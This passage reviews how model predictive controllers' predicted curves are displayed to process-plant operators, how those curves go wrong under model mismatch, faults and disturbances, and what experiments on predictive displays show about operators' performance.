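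Ranjan and Kaisare, who presented their testbed in 2020, also saw few systematic studies of operators' difficulties with MPC. The testbed simulates two reactors and a separator, with nine measurements and nine valves. At high temperatures, some of the desired product turns into an unwanted by-product. An MPC controls the product's composition by adjusting temperature setpoints. The operator works at a realistic console while the software records every keystroke and mouse movement, and researchers can add faults and track the operator's eyes. The MPC page is a table, so it could serve as the baseline in an experiment comparing numbers with curves.

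### A hundred variables on one screen

The Burnaby Refinery's controller has more than a hundred variables. When a display has a separate trend for each variable, Elnawawi and colleagues count four lines per trend: the measurement, the steady-state target and the two limits. Operators then have over 400 lines to check when something goes wrong. Adding a free and a planned prediction for each of the 64 CVs would add another 128.

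No screen can hold so many, so users spread them over pages and can't compare variables on different pages. If a variable barely moves between two distant limits, an axis that includes both limits also squashes the measurement and the target into nearly flat lines. Users have to hide the limits to see the movement, and then can't see how close the limits are.

Some faults show up in a single trend. For example, a steady-state target that keeps jumping between its limits may be caused by a poor model, a clamped variable or a broken instrument. But for many other faults, the cause appears on a different plot from the symptom, and more screen space would not help someone who doesn't know which plot to open.

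Suppose the refinery heater's outlet is at its upper temperature limit and the operator raises the crude flow by 10 m³/h. That alone would cool the outlet by 2 °C, so the MPC adds 40 m³/h of fuel to hold the temperature. Burning the extra fuel lowers the oxygen in the stack gas by 0.4 percentage points. In the model, crude flow has no direct effect on stack oxygen, so an operator who saw the oxygen fall and checked the table of gains would find no reason to suspect the crude flow.

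Elnawawi and colleagues explain how engineers find such links with a calculation called partial pivoting. They sort the MVs into those that the controller is free to move and those at their limits, and the CVs into those that the controller is holding at a limit and those floating between limits. This divides the table of gains into four blocks. The effective gain from a limited MV to a floating CV is then

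K₂₂ − K₂₁ K₁₁⁻¹ K₁₂,

where K₂₂ is the direct effect of the limited MVs on the floating CVs, K₁₂ is their effect on the held CVs, and K₁₁ and K₂₁ are the effects of the free MVs on the held and floating CVs. In the heater example, crude flow is the limited MV, fuel is the free MV, temperature is the held CV and oxygen is the floating CV. The direct effect is zero, and the formula gives

0 − (−0.01)(1 / 0.05)(−0.2) = −0.04

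percentage points of oxygen for every extra 1 m³/h of crude.

The effective gain can have the opposite sign to the direct one, so the controller may move a valve in what looks like the wrong direction. Engineers often do this analysis in their own spreadsheets. Elnawawi and colleagues propose interactive views that filter and reorder the table to show only the variables that matter under the present limits. These views leave out time because the optimiser does, so they can't replace a predicted curve. They could help select the few curves a console draws together, such as a CV near its limit and the MVs that are free to move it.

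### How Mirror Plant separates past from future

Mirror Plant is a simulator that runs a physical model of the plant alongside the real one. It also runs ahead of real time, forecasting the next hour in one or two minutes, as Hatsugai, Takano and Iketsuki describe in *HMI of Mirror Plant for Facilitating Forecast of Plant Operation*. The forecast assumes present operating conditions continue, so it is closer to a free prediction than to a planned one. If an MPC is controlling the plant, the forecast will omit its future moves unless engineers have included the MPC in the simulation.

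The forecast appears on the same operator station as the live measurements, so someone could mistake one for the other. Hatsugai and colleagues separate information by time and by source to prevent this. The trend screen shows the past on the left, the present in the middle and the future on the right, where the background is the complementary colour. The list of forecast alarms has the same background as the future half of the trend screen.

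The simulator also estimates quantities that no instrument measures, and the console shows these estimates in parentheses. The designers left a space after the opening parenthesis so that operators would not mistake it for the digit 1.

The last complete forecast appears as a solid line and the one in progress as a row of small circles, so an operator can watch the new forecast diverge from the old one. MPC displays could do the same, so that operators would not have to remember the old curve to notice that replanning had moved it.

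For each forecast alarm, the console shows the time remaining as a number and as a bar that shortens as the alarm gets closer. A log keeps the alarms from earlier forecasts, so engineers could count how many came true. Hatsugai and colleagues justify these choices with ergonomic principles and do not report a trial with operators. Still, separating past from future is easy, and the same reason for doing it applies to an MPC console.

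### Why operators switch the controller off

An MPC often takes over work that the operator used to do by hand, so the operator watches it critically. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators lose confidence in the controller if engineers leave early faults uncorrected. Later, when someone takes a variable out of service, the controller recalculates with those that remain, and on a large unit it may unexpectedly start moving other valves. An operator may question these moves even if they are correct. Forbes and colleagues suggest that several small controllers may be easier to follow than one large one, and the operator can switch one off while the others keep running. However, no single controller then optimises the whole process.

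Operators are sometimes right to switch the controller off. The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off* notes that a model may be wrong or missing, or that the controller's priorities may need adjusting to the operators' experience or to new objectives. It recommends that designers ask shift operators which variables they move by hand, which limits they watch and how they relieve those limits. A display should help operators distinguish these cases from those where the controller should stay on, so the share of time it stays on is a poor measure of whether the display works.

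Operators also switch the controller off when the plant is in trouble. For *Plant + Control System + Human*, Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) visited more than five refineries and spent over a week formally observing operations. They found that advanced control was all or nothing, and that staff typically turned it off in abnormal situations. By then it had pushed the plant against several limits at once, so there was little room for error and conditions could deteriorate quickly. This evidence is old and anecdotal, and Krebsbach and Musliner were arguing for a different kind of automation, but the danger they describe comes from running close to limits, which MPC still does.

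Once the MPC is off, only the free prediction is still useful, and a console that stops drawing it removes the curve when the operator needs it most. Honeywell's warm mode, in which the controller runs without moving any MV, suggests that a console could keep calculating the prediction.

Even an accurate curve shows what the controller plans, but not why. The refinery heater's move plan might show fuel falling because the incoming oil is getting warmer, the optimiser has chosen a lower temperature, or somebody has tightened a limit. The fuel line could look the same in all three cases. Forbes and colleagues therefore recommend highlighting the limits that keep a CV off target and discussing examples of correct but surprising moves with operators. Morrison and colleagues include a display that shows which other variables caused a change in a CV. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026) is a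 more recent attempt to explain a controller's moves.

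## How the curve goes wrong and what each error looks like

Bias correction makes every predicted curve start at the latest measurement, so any error is further along, in the part that hasn't happened yet. An operator usually can't see the error from one curve and has to compare it with earlier ones, which isn't possible on a console that draws only the newest curve.

The small heater illustrates the comparison. Its outlet is steady at 100 °C when someone raises the fuel by 1% and leaves it there. The model has a gain of 2 °C per 1%, so it predicts the outlet will settle at 102 °C. The table gives the end point of the free prediction each time the controller redraws it.

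| What is wrong | Curve's end after 5 min (°C) | After 10 min (°C) | After 15 min (°C) | Where the outlet really settles (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 102.00 | 102.00 | 102.00 | 102.00 |
| The true gain is 3 | 102.39 | 102.63 | 102.78 | 103.00 |
| The outlet responds 5 minutes late | 101.21 | 101.52 | 101.71 | 102.00 |
| The fuel valve is stuck | 101.21 | 100.74 | 100.45 | 100.00 |
| The thermometer is frozen | 101.21 | 100.74 | 100.45 | 102.00 |

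### Wrong gain

With a true gain of 3, the thermometer reads 101.18, 101.90 and 102.33 °C at the first three steps. The model predicted 100.79 °C for the first step, so the controller raises the whole curve by 0.39 °C, which moves the end of the curve to 102.39 °C. The new curve passes through 101.66 °C at the second step, but the reading is 0.24 °C higher, so the controller raises the curve by that amount. At the third step, it raises the curve by another 0.14 °C.

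Each curve starts in the right place, has a plausible shape and ends too low. The model underpredicts the eventual rise by 1 °C. This error appears gradually as the outlet responds, and the controller can correct only for the part that has already appeared, so the end of the curve becomes accurate at about the time the outlet temperature reaches its final value. If the upper limit were 102.5 °C, the outlet temperature would cross it after 18 minutes. With a correct model, the curve would show the crossing as soon as the fuel changed. With this model, the curve first shows it after 10 minutes, which leaves the operator 8 minutes to act.

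A wrong gain shows up after a fuel move as a run of corrections in the same direction, each smaller than the last. The readings would be identical, though, if the incoming oil warmed at the same moment, by enough to add 1 °C to the outlet temperature with the same time constant. Moving the fuel back to its starting value would distinguish the two causes. The outlet would then settle at 100 °C if the gain was wrong and at 101 °C if the oil was warmer.

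### Late responses, stuck valves and bad instruments

If the outlet responds 5 minutes later than the model predicts, the first reading is still 100 °C and the controller lowers the curve by 0.79 °C. The original end point of 102 °C was right, so this correction makes the end of the curve less accurate. When the response arrives, the corrections change direction and the end point rises back toward 102 °C. A heater that responds more slowly than its model predicts causes a similar dip in the end point after every move.

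A stuck fuel valve looks the same for the first 5 minutes. After that, the end of the curve keeps sinking towards 100 °C, and the predicted rise gets smaller at each update and never happens. A frozen thermometer produces the same curves, although the real outlet temperature is rising towards 102 °C. To tell the two faults apart, the operator has to look at other measurements. If the valve is stuck, the fuel flow doesn't reach its setpoint. If the thermometer is frozen, the fuel flow follows its setpoint, the stack oxygen falls, and the temperature trace loses its usual noise.

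Controllers handle some of these faults themselves. Qin and Badgwell's survey of products on sale around 1999 explains that each MV has a status from the simple loop beneath it. If that loop has reached the end of its range, the controller moves the MV only in the other direction. If someone has disabled the loop, the controller treats the MV as a measured disturbance. But a loop with a sticking valve may still report a healthy status. Retuning a loop can also make the predictions wrong, because the model of the outlet's response to a new fuel setpoint includes the time the loop takes to deliver the fuel.

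Most products in the survey recognised an instrument fault only when the reading went outside preset limits, so they generally missed drift within the normal range. Suppose the heater's thermometer slowly drifts until it reads 1 °C low. The controller adds 0.5% of fuel to keep the reading at 102 °C, while the real outlet temperature rises to 103 °C. The reading and the curve stay on target throughout, and the only sign of the drift on the MPC's display is an unexplained slow rise in fuel use.

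A failed measurement can make a prediction look perfect. When a less critical CV lost its measurement, Aspen's DMC-plus and Honeywell's RMPCT substituted the predicted value, so the prediction error was exactly zero. RMPCT dropped the variable after a set time, and both products switched off at once if the CV was critical. A display should therefore mark a substituted value clearly and stop showing a prediction error for it.

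Laboratory-style analysers cause a milder version of this problem, because they may produce a result only every few control cycles. Between results, the controller skips the correction and the curve relies on the model alone. The curve jumps when a result arrives, and an operator could mistake the jump for the start of a disturbance.

### A disturbance that keeps growing

In the second case, the fuel is at its lower limit, and the outlet is at 100 °C with an upper limit of 106 °C. An unmeasured disturbance then starts to add 1 °C every 5 minutes. The controller can't cut the fuel any further, so the free and planned predictions are the same. There have been no recent moves, so the model predicts no change.

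At the start, the controller draws a flat line at 100 °C. Five minutes later the outlet temperature is 101 °C, so it draws a flat line at 101 °C, and the next at 102 °C. After 25 minutes the line is at 105 °C, still inside the limit, and 5 minutes later the outlet reaches 106 °C. The curve never crosses the limit before the outlet does. It is no better than a persistence forecast, which assumes that a variable will stay at its present value. *MPC Introduction*, a set of lecture slides by Bequette, gives the original DMC equations that produce these flat lines.

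A straight line through the first two readings would have served the operator better than the model's curve. It reaches 106 °C at 30 minutes, which would have given 25 minutes' warning. Extending the trend isn't a good general rule, though. In the wrong-gain case, a line through 100 and 101.18 °C reaches 106 °C after about 25 minutes, although the outlet will settle at 103 °C. The model's curve is much closer to the truth in that case, even with a gain that is a third too low.

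It helps to draw the past readings and the prediction on the same axes. In the second case, the operator would see a steady climb that goes flat at the present moment, with the corner moving up at every update. A real heater seldom stops warming just when the controller redraws its curve, so a corner that keeps coming back is good evidence of a disturbance that the correction doesn't fit.

### Correcting the slope as well as the height

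Some controllers can tilt the curve as well as shift it. For integrating variables such as tank levels, Qin and Badgwell describe a setting in DMC-plus called the rotation factor, which determines how much of each prediction error the controller attributes to a steady accumulation. If e is the latest error and a is the rotation factor, the correction j steps ahead is

(1 + a j) e.

With a = 0, this is ordinary bias correction.

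The heater's outlet temperature is not an integrating variable, so it would normally get the flat correction, but the same formula can be used to show the effect of tilting. With a = 0.5, the first reading of 101 °C raises the curve by 1 °C and tilts it upwards by 0.5 °C per step, so the curve reaches 106 °C at 55 minutes. The next three readings change the predicted time to 37, 32 and 31 minutes. The second forecast is good enough to act on, and the operator has it 20 minutes before the outlet reaches the limit.

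The drawback of tilting the curve is that it amplifies noise. A single reading that is 0.2 °C too high raises the end of a flat curve by 0.2 °C but raises the tilted curve by 1.4 °C an hour ahead. The tilted curve also keeps climbing for several readings after the disturbance has stopped growing. Qin and Badgwell report that engineers find the rotation factor difficult to choose and that control of noisy integrating variables is often poor.

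They recommend a Kalman filter instead, although it can't estimate more separate constant disturbances than there are measured outputs. With one thermometer, it can allow for either poorer fuel gas or an offset in the reading, but not both. At the time of the survey, only two commercial products used a Kalman filter for this purpose. Liu and Sharma write that Aspen's nonlinear DMC3 controllers now use an extended Kalman filter.

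### Outside the tested region

A curve can be accurate for months and then go wrong when the plant moves to a new operating range. In a plant test, engineers typically step each MV 8 to 15 times over 5 to 15 days, and Qin and Badgwell warn that models fitted to such data generally can't predict accurately outside the range it covers. If the heater's gain is 2 near 100 °C but 3 near 110 °C, the creeping end point from the first case will appear only after someone raises the temperature limit. The curve's good record near 100 °C is little help at the higher temperature, and the economic optimiser will move the plant there as soon as that is profitable.

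DMC3 has a safeguard against this. Liu and Sharma explain that engineers set validity limits, the range over which the controller may use an MV for prediction. If an operator sets operating limits outside that range, the controller stops moving the MV and treats it as a disturbance variable. The MV's move plan would then disappear from a display, and without an explanation the operator might think the controller had failed.

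In the common type of neural network that Qin and Badgwell describe, the predicted effect of changing an input falls towards zero outside the training data, so the curve barely responds to large planned moves. Aspen's nonlinear controller, Aspen Target, calculated a model confidence index and gradually switched off the network's contribution when the index was poor, leaving a linear model. Showing that index next to the curve would help an operator.

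### Changed limits and jumping targets

Even when the model is accurate, the curve can be out of date. If an operator lowers the heater's upper limit from 106 to 104 °C just after the controller has drawn a curve ending at 105 °C, the screen will show a predicted violation until the next cycle, when the controller may correct it completely. Marking the curve as out of date, or recalculating it at once, would avoid the false alarm.

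A changed limit can also reverse a move. Elnawawi and colleagues give an example with two MVs in which one extra CV limit shifts the economic optimum to a different corner of the permitted region, so the controller has to lower an MV it was going to raise. On screen, several curves and targets would change together while the measurements continued to match the predictions. This suggests a change in limits or costs, since an error in the model or an instrument would normally produce a gap between measurement and prediction.

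Noise or model-plant mismatch can also make the steady-state targets jump. Either can shift the boundaries of the feasible region slightly from one cycle to the next, so that the optimum switches back and forth between corners. Engineers can smooth the measurements or penalise changes in the target, but Qin and Badgwell note that both remedies slow the response to real disturbances. A quadratic optimiser's targets tend to jump less because its optimum can lie between corners.

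Occasionally the curve disappears because the controller has switched itself off. DMC-plus did this if its plan ended too far from the steady-state target or if it couldn't find a way to level out an integrating variable. With such a controller, operators can take a growing gap between the end of the plan and the target as a sign that they may soon have to run the plant by hand.

### A horizon that is too short

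A short horizon can hide the part of the response that matters. In Bequette's reactor example, the product concentration first moves the wrong way after a change in flow. The first four step-response coefficients are negative and the later ones are positive, so a curve that stopped after four steps would show the change making the concentration worse when it will eventually improve it.

The controller has the same problem. With one planned move and no move suppression, Bequette's controller is stable if it predicts eight steps ahead but unstable if it predicts only seven. Over seven steps, the wrong-way part of the response outweighs the rest, so the controller moves the flow in the wrong direction. Including the eighth step makes the sum of the response coefficients positive.

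The error is milder for the small heater, whose four-step curve ended a little too low. A display can usually avoid this error by extending the free prediction until it levels off. The extension requires only the model and the past moves, so it doesn't affect the controller's own horizon.

Long horizons can reduce accuracy in some products. Qin and Badgwell explain that controllers built on lists of coefficients work less well when a plant has both fast and slow responses. To keep the lists to a reasonable length, engineers typically use coarser time steps, which lose some accuracy in the fast responses. The near end of the curve may then miss a quick peak even though the far end is right.

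### Good control with a poor curve

A controller can work well despite many of these errors because it replans at every step and so doesn't need an accurate forecast for the next hour. For a stable plant, bias correction also removes lasting gaps between the measurement and its target, because the controller keeps adjusting the MV until the two match. Qin and Badgwell call the assumption behind bias correction probably the best one for stable plants when nothing is known about the disturbances.

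In the heater example, a model with the wrong gain can bring the outlet to its target faster than a perfect model would. Suppose the true gain is 3 °C per 1% of fuel, the model's gain is 2 and the target is 102 °C. Using the one-move plan from earlier, the controller first adds 1.40% of fuel. The outlet reaches 101.65 °C after 5 minutes, so the controller takes off 0.61%, and the next two readings are 101.94 and 101.99 °C. With a perfect model, the three readings would have been 101.10, 101.60 and 101.82 °C. Because the model underestimates the gain, the controller adds more fuel at first, which happens to offset its cautious plan. Tsai, Gopaluni and colleagues also note that mismatch can improve performance, in *A Novel Algorithm for Model-Plant Mismatch Detection for Model Predictive Controllers*. The heater's true gain would have to exceed about 7 °C per 1% before the outlet began to swing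 more and more widely. A more aggressive controller would tolerate less mismatch.

The curve was much worse than the control. Just before the second move, the free prediction ended at 103.35 °C, but the outlet would have settled at 104.20 °C if the fuel had stayed where it was. This 0.85 °C error does no harm while the MPC is on, because the controller cuts the fuel long before the outlet reaches that temperature. But if the operator switches the MPC off at that moment because the curve stays below a limit of 104 °C, the outlet will exceed the limit.

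So the reply is right about control but doesn't settle whether an operator should rely on the curve. Feedback protects the plant only while the controller can still make useful moves. In the second case the controller had none left, just when the operator most needed to know what would happen over the next half hour. Both cases are calculations for a very simple heater. They show how a curve can mislead someone, but incident records from real plants would be needed to say how often this happens and with what consequences.

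### Finding mismatch from prediction errors

The controller already has the data needed to expose many of these faults. In the original DMC method, as Bequette describes it, the controller adds the latest gap to the model's output without changing the model, which runs on past moves alone. In the wrong-gain case, the uncorrected model predicts rises of 0.79, 1.26 and 1.55 °C, and the measured rises are about 1.5 times as large at every step. That constant ratio points to an error in the gain. An engineer could make this comparison using the unbiased model value on the old Honeywell page, although that value is confusing for an operator.

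Liu and Sharma prefer to monitor the accumulated prediction error rather than the latest one, because it reveals errors that persist. In the wrong-gain case, the individual corrections shrink, which looks like improvement, but their sum grows to almost 0.8 °C. DMC3's average error reacts more slowly. Each new value is 96.5% of the old average plus 3.5% of the latest error, so on a one-minute cycle the average takes about 20 minutes to register half of a sudden, lasting change. This average is better suited to a weekly check of the model than to warning an operator.

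On a large unit, repeating the whole plant test is expensive, so engineers also need to know which part of the model is wrong. Checking which MV the prediction errors rise and fall with can mislead them, because the controller moves many MVs together. If it usually raises fuel and air at the same time and only the fuel model is wrong, the errors will rise and fall with the air too.

*Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis*, by Badwe, Shah and colleagues, removes the overlap between manipulated variables (MVs). The method first keeps only the part of each MV's movement that setpoint changes caused, because a disturbance affects both the MVs and the prediction errors and would link them even if the model were perfect. Then, for each MV, it subtracts whatever the other MVs can explain from both that MV and the prediction error, and correlates what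 is left.

They tested the method on a simulated unit with three CVs and a day of one-minute data. The model's gains from the first MV to two of the CVs were 50% too low. The first CV's errors had an ordinary correlation of −0.63 with the first MV and −0.88 with the third, so the correlation was strongest for an MV whose model was correct. The partial correlations were 0.38 for the first MV and less than 0.1 for the others. In another run, the responses to the first MV came two minutes later than the model assumed, and the method again identified the right MV.

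The method needs setpoint changes. Without them, the errors and the moves are linked only through the controller's own formula, and the data contain no information about the size of the mismatch. Badwe and colleagues expect the steady-state optimiser to change the targets often enough, but it may not do so in a plant that stays at the same limits for days. *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch Using Stepwise Method for Model-Based Control* notes that a large partial correlation indicates serious mismatch, but a small one doesn't rule it out. *Autocovariance-Based Plant-Model Mismatch Estimation for Linear MPC with Measurable Disturbances* instead estimates the size of the mismatch from how strongly each CV's values are related to earlier values of the same CV and of other CVs.

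These methods help an engineer decide which part of a model to refit. They require long records, so an operator can't use them to check whether the curve on the screen is right about the next 30 minutes. Old predictions left on the screen, as in Mirror Plant, would be more useful for that. In the wrong-gain case, the old curves would all lie below the readings that followed. In the growing-disturbance case, they would be flat lines, each higher than the last, below steadily rising readings.

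## Experiments on operators given right and wrong predictions

People who control a slow process by hand usually do better when they can see an accurate prediction. Most of the older experiments tested manual control, so they apply most directly to an operator who has switched the MPC off. When the MPC is on, it makes the moves and the operator has to judge whether to let it continue. Experiments on manual control provide much less evidence about that judgement.

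### Stopping a moving point

Predictive displays are older than MPC. In 1953, Ziebolz and Paynter proposed forecasting a system's behavior by running a model of it much faster than real time and repeatedly restarting the model from the latest measurements. A few years later, Kelley turned the idea into an instrument for human operators.

Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, a report for NASA, classifies predictive displays by their assumptions about future moves. On-line prediction shows what will happen if the person leaves the control where it is, so it is a free prediction. Exploratory prediction shows the effect of a move the person is considering, much like the "What If" button in the MPC Elucidator. Supervisory prediction includes a model of an automatic controller, so it is the closest of the three to an MPC's planned prediction. Warner tested only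 on-line and exploratory prediction.

The task was to bring a point of light to a line on a screen and stop it there as quickly as possible. The control stick could accelerate the point to the left or right at a fixed rate, or let it coast. From rest, the fastest method is to accelerate for half the distance and then reverse the stick. If the point starts a distance d from the line and accelerates at K, the reversal should come after

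t = √(d/K).

For example, a point that starts 4 inches away and accelerates at 1 inch per second squared should reverse after 2 seconds, when it is moving at 2 inches per second. If the person reverses late by a time Δt, the point stops beyond the line by

2VΔt + KΔt²,

where V is the speed at the correct moment of reversal. A delay of a tenth of a second gives an overshoot of about 0.4 inches.

Without a predictor, the person has to judge two seconds ahead where the point will stop. Exploratory prediction shows the path that would follow an immediate reversal, so the person only has to watch the screen and pull a trigger when that path just touches the line.

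Five undergraduates practised for an hour a day over thirteen days, on 36 combinations of starting position, speed and acceleration. Each day they used exploratory prediction first, then on-line prediction, then the plain display, so any benefit from practice favoured the plain display. Warner found that their timing with exploratory prediction was equally accurate whatever the system's settings, and that on-line prediction was nearly as good. With the plain display, results varied more and generally got worse as the students had to think further ahead.

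This is good evidence that a prediction helps when a person would otherwise have to extrapolate over several seconds. But the conditions were very different from those in a control room, because the point followed a simple law that the model could reproduce and the students had only one thing to watch. Warner also wanted further studies comparing predictive displays with semi-automatic systems, in which a display shows the person what to do.

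### A simulated reactor

Goillau's doctoral thesis at Loughborough, *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (1978), tested predictors in chemical process control. In five-minute trials, sixteen students and research workers ran a simulated stirred-tank reactor by adjusting the flow in, the flow out and the heating or cooling. Output was highest when they kept the tank full without overflowing and the temperature near 50 degrees.

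Every participant worked with no predictor, with a "perfect" predictor and with a simple one. The perfect predictor ran the simulation itself faster than real time to show the temperature over the next minute. The simple one fitted a curve through the last three temperatures and extended it. For half the participants, the temperature of the incoming liquid wandered randomly by up to 10 degrees either way.

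Participants made significantly less product with the simple extrapolation than with no predictor at all. Its predicted curve fluctuated because Goillau had not smoothed the temperatures, and extending a fitted curve magnifies small errors. With readings 10 seconds apart, for example, an error of 0.1 degrees in the newest reading would move the one-minute forecast by 2.8 degrees. Participants always used this predictor second or third, so lack of practice doesn't explain the poor result.

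Operators did not do significantly better with the perfect predictor than with none. On average it helped when the incoming temperature varied and hurt slightly when it didn't, and the largest gain was 4.5%. Without the disturbance, the temperature tended to drift down towards 50 degrees by itself, so there was little to predict. Eleven of the sixteen operators still preferred the perfect predictor, so their preference is a poor measure of a display's value.

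Two participants asked for a prediction of their production rate, since temperature mattered only because it affected that rate. Similarly, the curve on an MPC display may accurately predict a temperature that has little to do with the operator's present decision.

### Two unstable meters

In the next experiment, Goillau replaced the reactor with two meters whose pointers drifted unless someone kept correcting them. Fifteen students had to hold both pointers between 45 and 55 on a scale of 100, but could see only one at a time. Goillau varied how quickly the pointers responded, the size of the random disturbances, the type of predictor and how far ahead it predicted, from 5 to 30 seconds.

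Prediction helped much more here. A simple extrapolation, which noise did not degrade this time, cut the average time outside the limits by up to 40%, and an exact model cut it by up to 70%. Without a predictor, the students tended to push the controls from one extreme to the other, whereas with the exact model and a longer prediction they mostly made small adjustments near the centre.

With slow pointers, the students kept the meters within limits almost as well using the simple extrapolation as using the exact model, though they had to work the controls harder. The exact model was worth using only for faster pointers. This suggests that a display for a slow variable may not need a very accurate model if the operator can keep correcting the plant. An operator who has to decide now whether to cut the feed in an hour cannot rely on repeated small corrections.

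### Experienced operators at a batch kettle

Goillau then took a predictor to Warren Spring Laboratory, a British research establishment that had experienced operators and a 90-gallon reactor known as the batch kettle. The vessel, pumps and instruments were real, but water replaced the chemicals, and a computer simulated the reaction and heated the kettle to match. During the reaction, the operators had to hold the temperature within 5 °C of 60 °C and the pH within 1 of 7.

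The predictor was a chart recorder with four pens. One drew the variable's present value, and the others marked its predicted values 10, 20 and 30 seconds ahead. Goillau had learned from the reactor experiment, so the computer smoothed the readings and extended them in a straight line. Four operators used the recorder to predict temperature and four to predict pH, which they had asked for. Each operator also worked without the predictor, and half of each group started with it.

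With temperature prediction, the average calculated profit per batch rose from £80 to £138, and the conversion of ingredients to product rose by 1.8%. Both gains were statistically significant. With pH prediction, profit rose only from £70 to £78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pH changed faster than the temperature, so a straight-line prediction suited it less well.

These results are among the most relevant for a control room, but the £58 gain is hard to explain. The published analysis of variance implies that all four operators gained between about £51 and £66 per batch, which is remarkably close agreement for people running a real kettle. Yet the typical variation in temperature fell by only about half a degree, which was not quite statistically significant, and the operators said the temperature pens were nice to look at but not of much practical use.

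Goillau suggests that the operators used the pens without realising it, and doubts that a wish to please the experimenter could produce such a consistent gain. That argument is weak, because the operators knew when they were using the new recorder, and extra care on those runs could have raised all four scores. Profit also depended on the length of the batch and the use of steam, water and ingredients, so they could have raised it without controlling the temperature much better. The result justifies a larger trial, but it doesn't give engineers reason to expect a similar gain from an MPC display.

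The kettle result also conflicts with the common view that predictors are mainly useful for training, because the kettle's operators had run it for up to several years and still did better, though perhaps not because of the prediction. According to Goillau's review of earlier studies, Rouse and Bernotat found that people with and without predictors eventually reached similar levels of performance, but those with predictors got there sooner. If this applied generally, experienced operators would gain little from predictors.

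### Nuclear and power plants

In 1982, Clark, Banks and colleagues argued in *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms* that nuclear plants should use predictors. Their example is the water level in a boiling-water reactor, which operators control by hand during startup, shutdown and low-power running. The screen shows the water level over the past 40 seconds and its predicted level over the next 40, between a high level that would trip the turbine and a low level that would shut down the reactor.

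Suppose the water level is slowly falling because slightly too little water is entering. If the operator opens the feedwater valve much too far, the predicted line immediately climbs steeply, and the operator can reduce the flow before the real level has moved much. Without the prediction, the operator has to make a change, wait for a trend to appear and adjust again.

The example is convincing, but Clark and colleagues did not test the display with operators. They call the earlier findings "almost unequivocal", although those came mainly from simulated aircraft, spacecraft and submarines. They also concede that some of the first experiments were closer to demonstrations. They give good reasons why a display that works for a submarine may not work for a reactor. Plants differ by type, manufacturer and age, so each would need its own model, and engineers did not fully understand how all the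 important variables affect one another.

Lau, Bernard, Kwok and Lanning (1988) later studied the same question at MIT's research reactor. Yin, Wickens, Helander and Laberge (2015) studied predictive displays in a process schematic, the kind of drawing of vessels and pipes that operators normally watch.

Parush, Shtub and Shavit (2001), in *The Application of Project control Techniques to Process Control*, studied a task closer to supervising an automated plant. They used methods for tracking progress in project management to design displays for a simulated power station. Participants had to detect and deal with faults that affected either one part of the plant or all of it. They responded significantly faster with time-related displays, both with and without prediction.

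### Prediction or just a trend?

In the power-station study, people also responded faster with a time-related display that had no prediction. This is a problem for much of this research, because part of the benefit of a predictive display may come from seeing how the plant has been changing. Parush and colleagues recommend including prediction, but shorter response times with both kinds of display do not establish how much the prediction added.

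Two earlier spacecraft rendezvous experiments by McCoy and Frost, which Goillau describes, had the same weakness, because neither compared a prediction with a display of past positions. In one, operators did better with a display of past positions than with the present position alone. In the other, adding a prediction to the present position saved fuel and gave smoother paths. Clark and colleagues themselves write that a display of past movement improves performance "dramatically". Such a display is also much easier to build than a predictive one, which makes it a serious alternative.

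Goillau's students had meters rather than trend plots, so a plot of past values might have given them some of the same help. The kettle experiment is a fairer test, because the operators' old recorder already drew such a plot. But the new pens had no model of the kettle and only extended the plot's recent trend in a straight line. If the pens caused the gain in profit, they did so by making that trend easier to see.

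This matters when deciding whether to show an MPC's curve. A model is most useful when the trend misleads, as when a temperature is still rising but earlier moves will soon bring it down. If a straight line through recent readings helps operators just as much, the plant can display that without access to the controller's internal data. The MPC's curve should be better after a large move or a measured disturbance, but this is an inference from how the controller works, not something these experiments measured.

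### When the prediction is wrong

Warner reports that Bernotat found inaccurate predictions better than none for controlling a system that swings back and forth. Kelley found the same in an early study, but the less accurate the model, the shorter the useful prediction and the longer people took to learn to control the system.

Even an exact model makes wrong predictions when disturbances are unpredictable. In Goillau's meter experiment, the exact predictor accounted for how the pointers would respond to the controls but not for when the next disturbance would arrive. With fast pointers and no disturbances, students did best when the prediction extended about 23 seconds ahead. The best length fell to 15 seconds with moderate disturbances and to about 10 with large ones. Longer predictions made the students' control worse, although it was still better than with no predictor.

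Most of the students didn't notice that the disturbances had changed between trials. Several said the pointer sometimes moved by itself or didn't follow the controls. All but one reported steering by the end of the predicted curve, the part that disturbances make least reliable. Other researchers had reported that people used the beginning or middle of a predicted path, so the part people use may depend on the task. A display that drew every part of the curve equally boldly would not discourage people from steering by the end.

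An MPC's curve has the same weakness, since it is normally calculated with unmeasured disturbances held at their current values. The exact figures don't apply to plants such as a refinery heater, which takes over an hour to settle and which operators don't watch continuously. But the useful length of a curve probably also shrinks when the plant is more disturbed. Kelley found that people controlling a simulated submarine chose shorter predictions as its speed increased, so letting operators adjust the length of the curve may help.

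Scheduling experiments tested a different kind of error, caused by uncertain inputs to the prediction. In Laios's simulated steelworks, people decided which furnace should reheat each ingot. According to Goillau, a tool for planning ahead cut scheduling errors by 75% when ingots arrived exactly as expected, but brought no significant improvement when arrival times were uncertain.

Laios then replaced the single estimate of each arrival time with the range in which the ingot might arrive, and performance improved significantly. Narrowing the ranges by about 20% did not improve it further. The ranges probably helped because people could leave room in the schedule for late ingots. An MPC operator could use an uncertainty band around a predicted temperature in a similar way, by acting when the band crosses a limit even if the central line does not. The result is a good reason to try such bands,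 but the experiment had only eight participants and doesn't prove that they would help an MPC operator.

In Goillau's version of the furnace task, students did worse once the arrivals became uncertain, even though they could see the arrival ranges. They did a little better when Goillau increased the uncertainty further, apparently because they stopped using the aid as intended. A very unreliable prediction may therefore do less harm than a moderately unreliable one, because people can tell that it is useless.

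Aviation researchers have studied unreliable predictions more directly. Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) examined the reliability of displays that predict where other aircraft will go, and Herdener and colleagues (2016) examined people's overconfidence in projected paths. MPC operators face similar questions, but an aircraft's path does not come from a controller that revises its plan every minute.

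### How a prediction can mislead an operator

A curve can mislead someone in several ways, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Way of being misled | Evidence from process operators | Evidence from students or aviation |
|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | None in these experiments | Indirect, from students who did not notice larger disturbances |
| Needless intervention | None in these experiments | A simulated aircraft-guidance task |
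| Reading a plan as a forecast | None; inferred from how MPC works | None; the participants had no automatic plan to read |
| Looking less at measurements | None in these experiments | Suggestive, from students' accounts |
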